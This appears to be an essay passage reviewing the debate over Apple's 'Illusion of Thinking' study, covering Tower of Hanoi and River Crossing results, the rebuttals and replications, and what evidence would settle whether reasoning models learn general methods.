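In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported case for the sceptics. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

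In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight discs. A larger tower needs more moves but no new method, so a model that had learned the method might be expected to solve larger towers too. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. Near the size at which they failed, they also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

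Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and writing out a move takes about 10 tokens, which gives these lengths:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

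With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can't write out the solution for 13 discs. But Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before this limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. Chan saw something similar when repeating the experiment. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it.

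An accumulation of small errors could also explain the failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 255 moves in about 77% of attempts and 1,023 moves in about 36%. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the errors came too early for this. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. A constant error rate would have to be about 2.5% per move to produce this, and the model would then fail the five-disc puzzle about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so its error rate must have risen with the number of discs.

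The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which are impossible to solve, and counted the models' answers as failures. The revised version leaves these puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their conclusion stands, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. They suggest that larger versions of River Crossing may be rare on the web. If so, the results partly reflect how familiar the models were with the puzzle.

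Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen later described it as a joke filled with errors. Marcus used this to defend the Apple study in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The comment was still correct about the impossible puzzles, and Chan made the same point independently.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out long outputs as the cause, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position with each request. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves that led back to earlier positions. The study used only one model and ten attempts per size, but it suggests that output length is unlikely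 to explain the whole failure.

The same model reliably solved River Crossing for 100 pairs with a boat for four. This version is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings, without separating any actor from their agent. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. A long solution alone therefore does not make a puzzle too hard for a model if the same simple step works throughout.

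Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Chan sees this kind of ability as evidence that the models understand the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is probably in the training data, so writing it proves little. A variation on the puzzle would be more informative. For example, the standard program no longer works if the rules forbid moving discs directly between the two outer pegs.

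These experiments show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand. This is a real limitation, but narrower than an inability to reason. Chan would also expect to make a mistake when writing out 1,023 moves, and would write a program instead.

The results may not apply to current models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk in how developers trained earlier models, and that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem. Kambhampati thinks that newer models can follow a procedure for longer, but that most of the time they probably still haven't learned the algorithm. Testing models on larger puzzles could help decide between these views. A model that has learned the algorithm should make errors at about the same rate per move regardless of the number of discs, while one that can only follow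 the procedure for longer should suddenly get worse at some larger size.

### What would count against each side

Sceptics can accept that models sometimes reason and still argue that their success depends too much on how closely a problem resembles their training data, and that models often fail to notice when the resemblance is misleading. If so, good scores on familiar problems would be weak evidence of ability on unfamiliar ones. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is hard to explain as retrieval of a similar solution, but one success does not show that models are reliable. The evidence against the sceptics would be stronger if models did as well on newly written altered problems as on equally difficult originals, including in subjects where such alterations are rare.

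The best argument that models do reason is that they have learned general methods but sometimes fail to use them, and that these failures are becoming rarer. This argument would be hard to defend if models kept failing after someone had pointed out the changed condition, on problems where they could do every necessary step separately. It would also be hard to defend if scores rose on published altered problems but fell back whenever researchers wrote a new set in the same way, which would suggest that the models had only added the published alterations to the problems they already knew.
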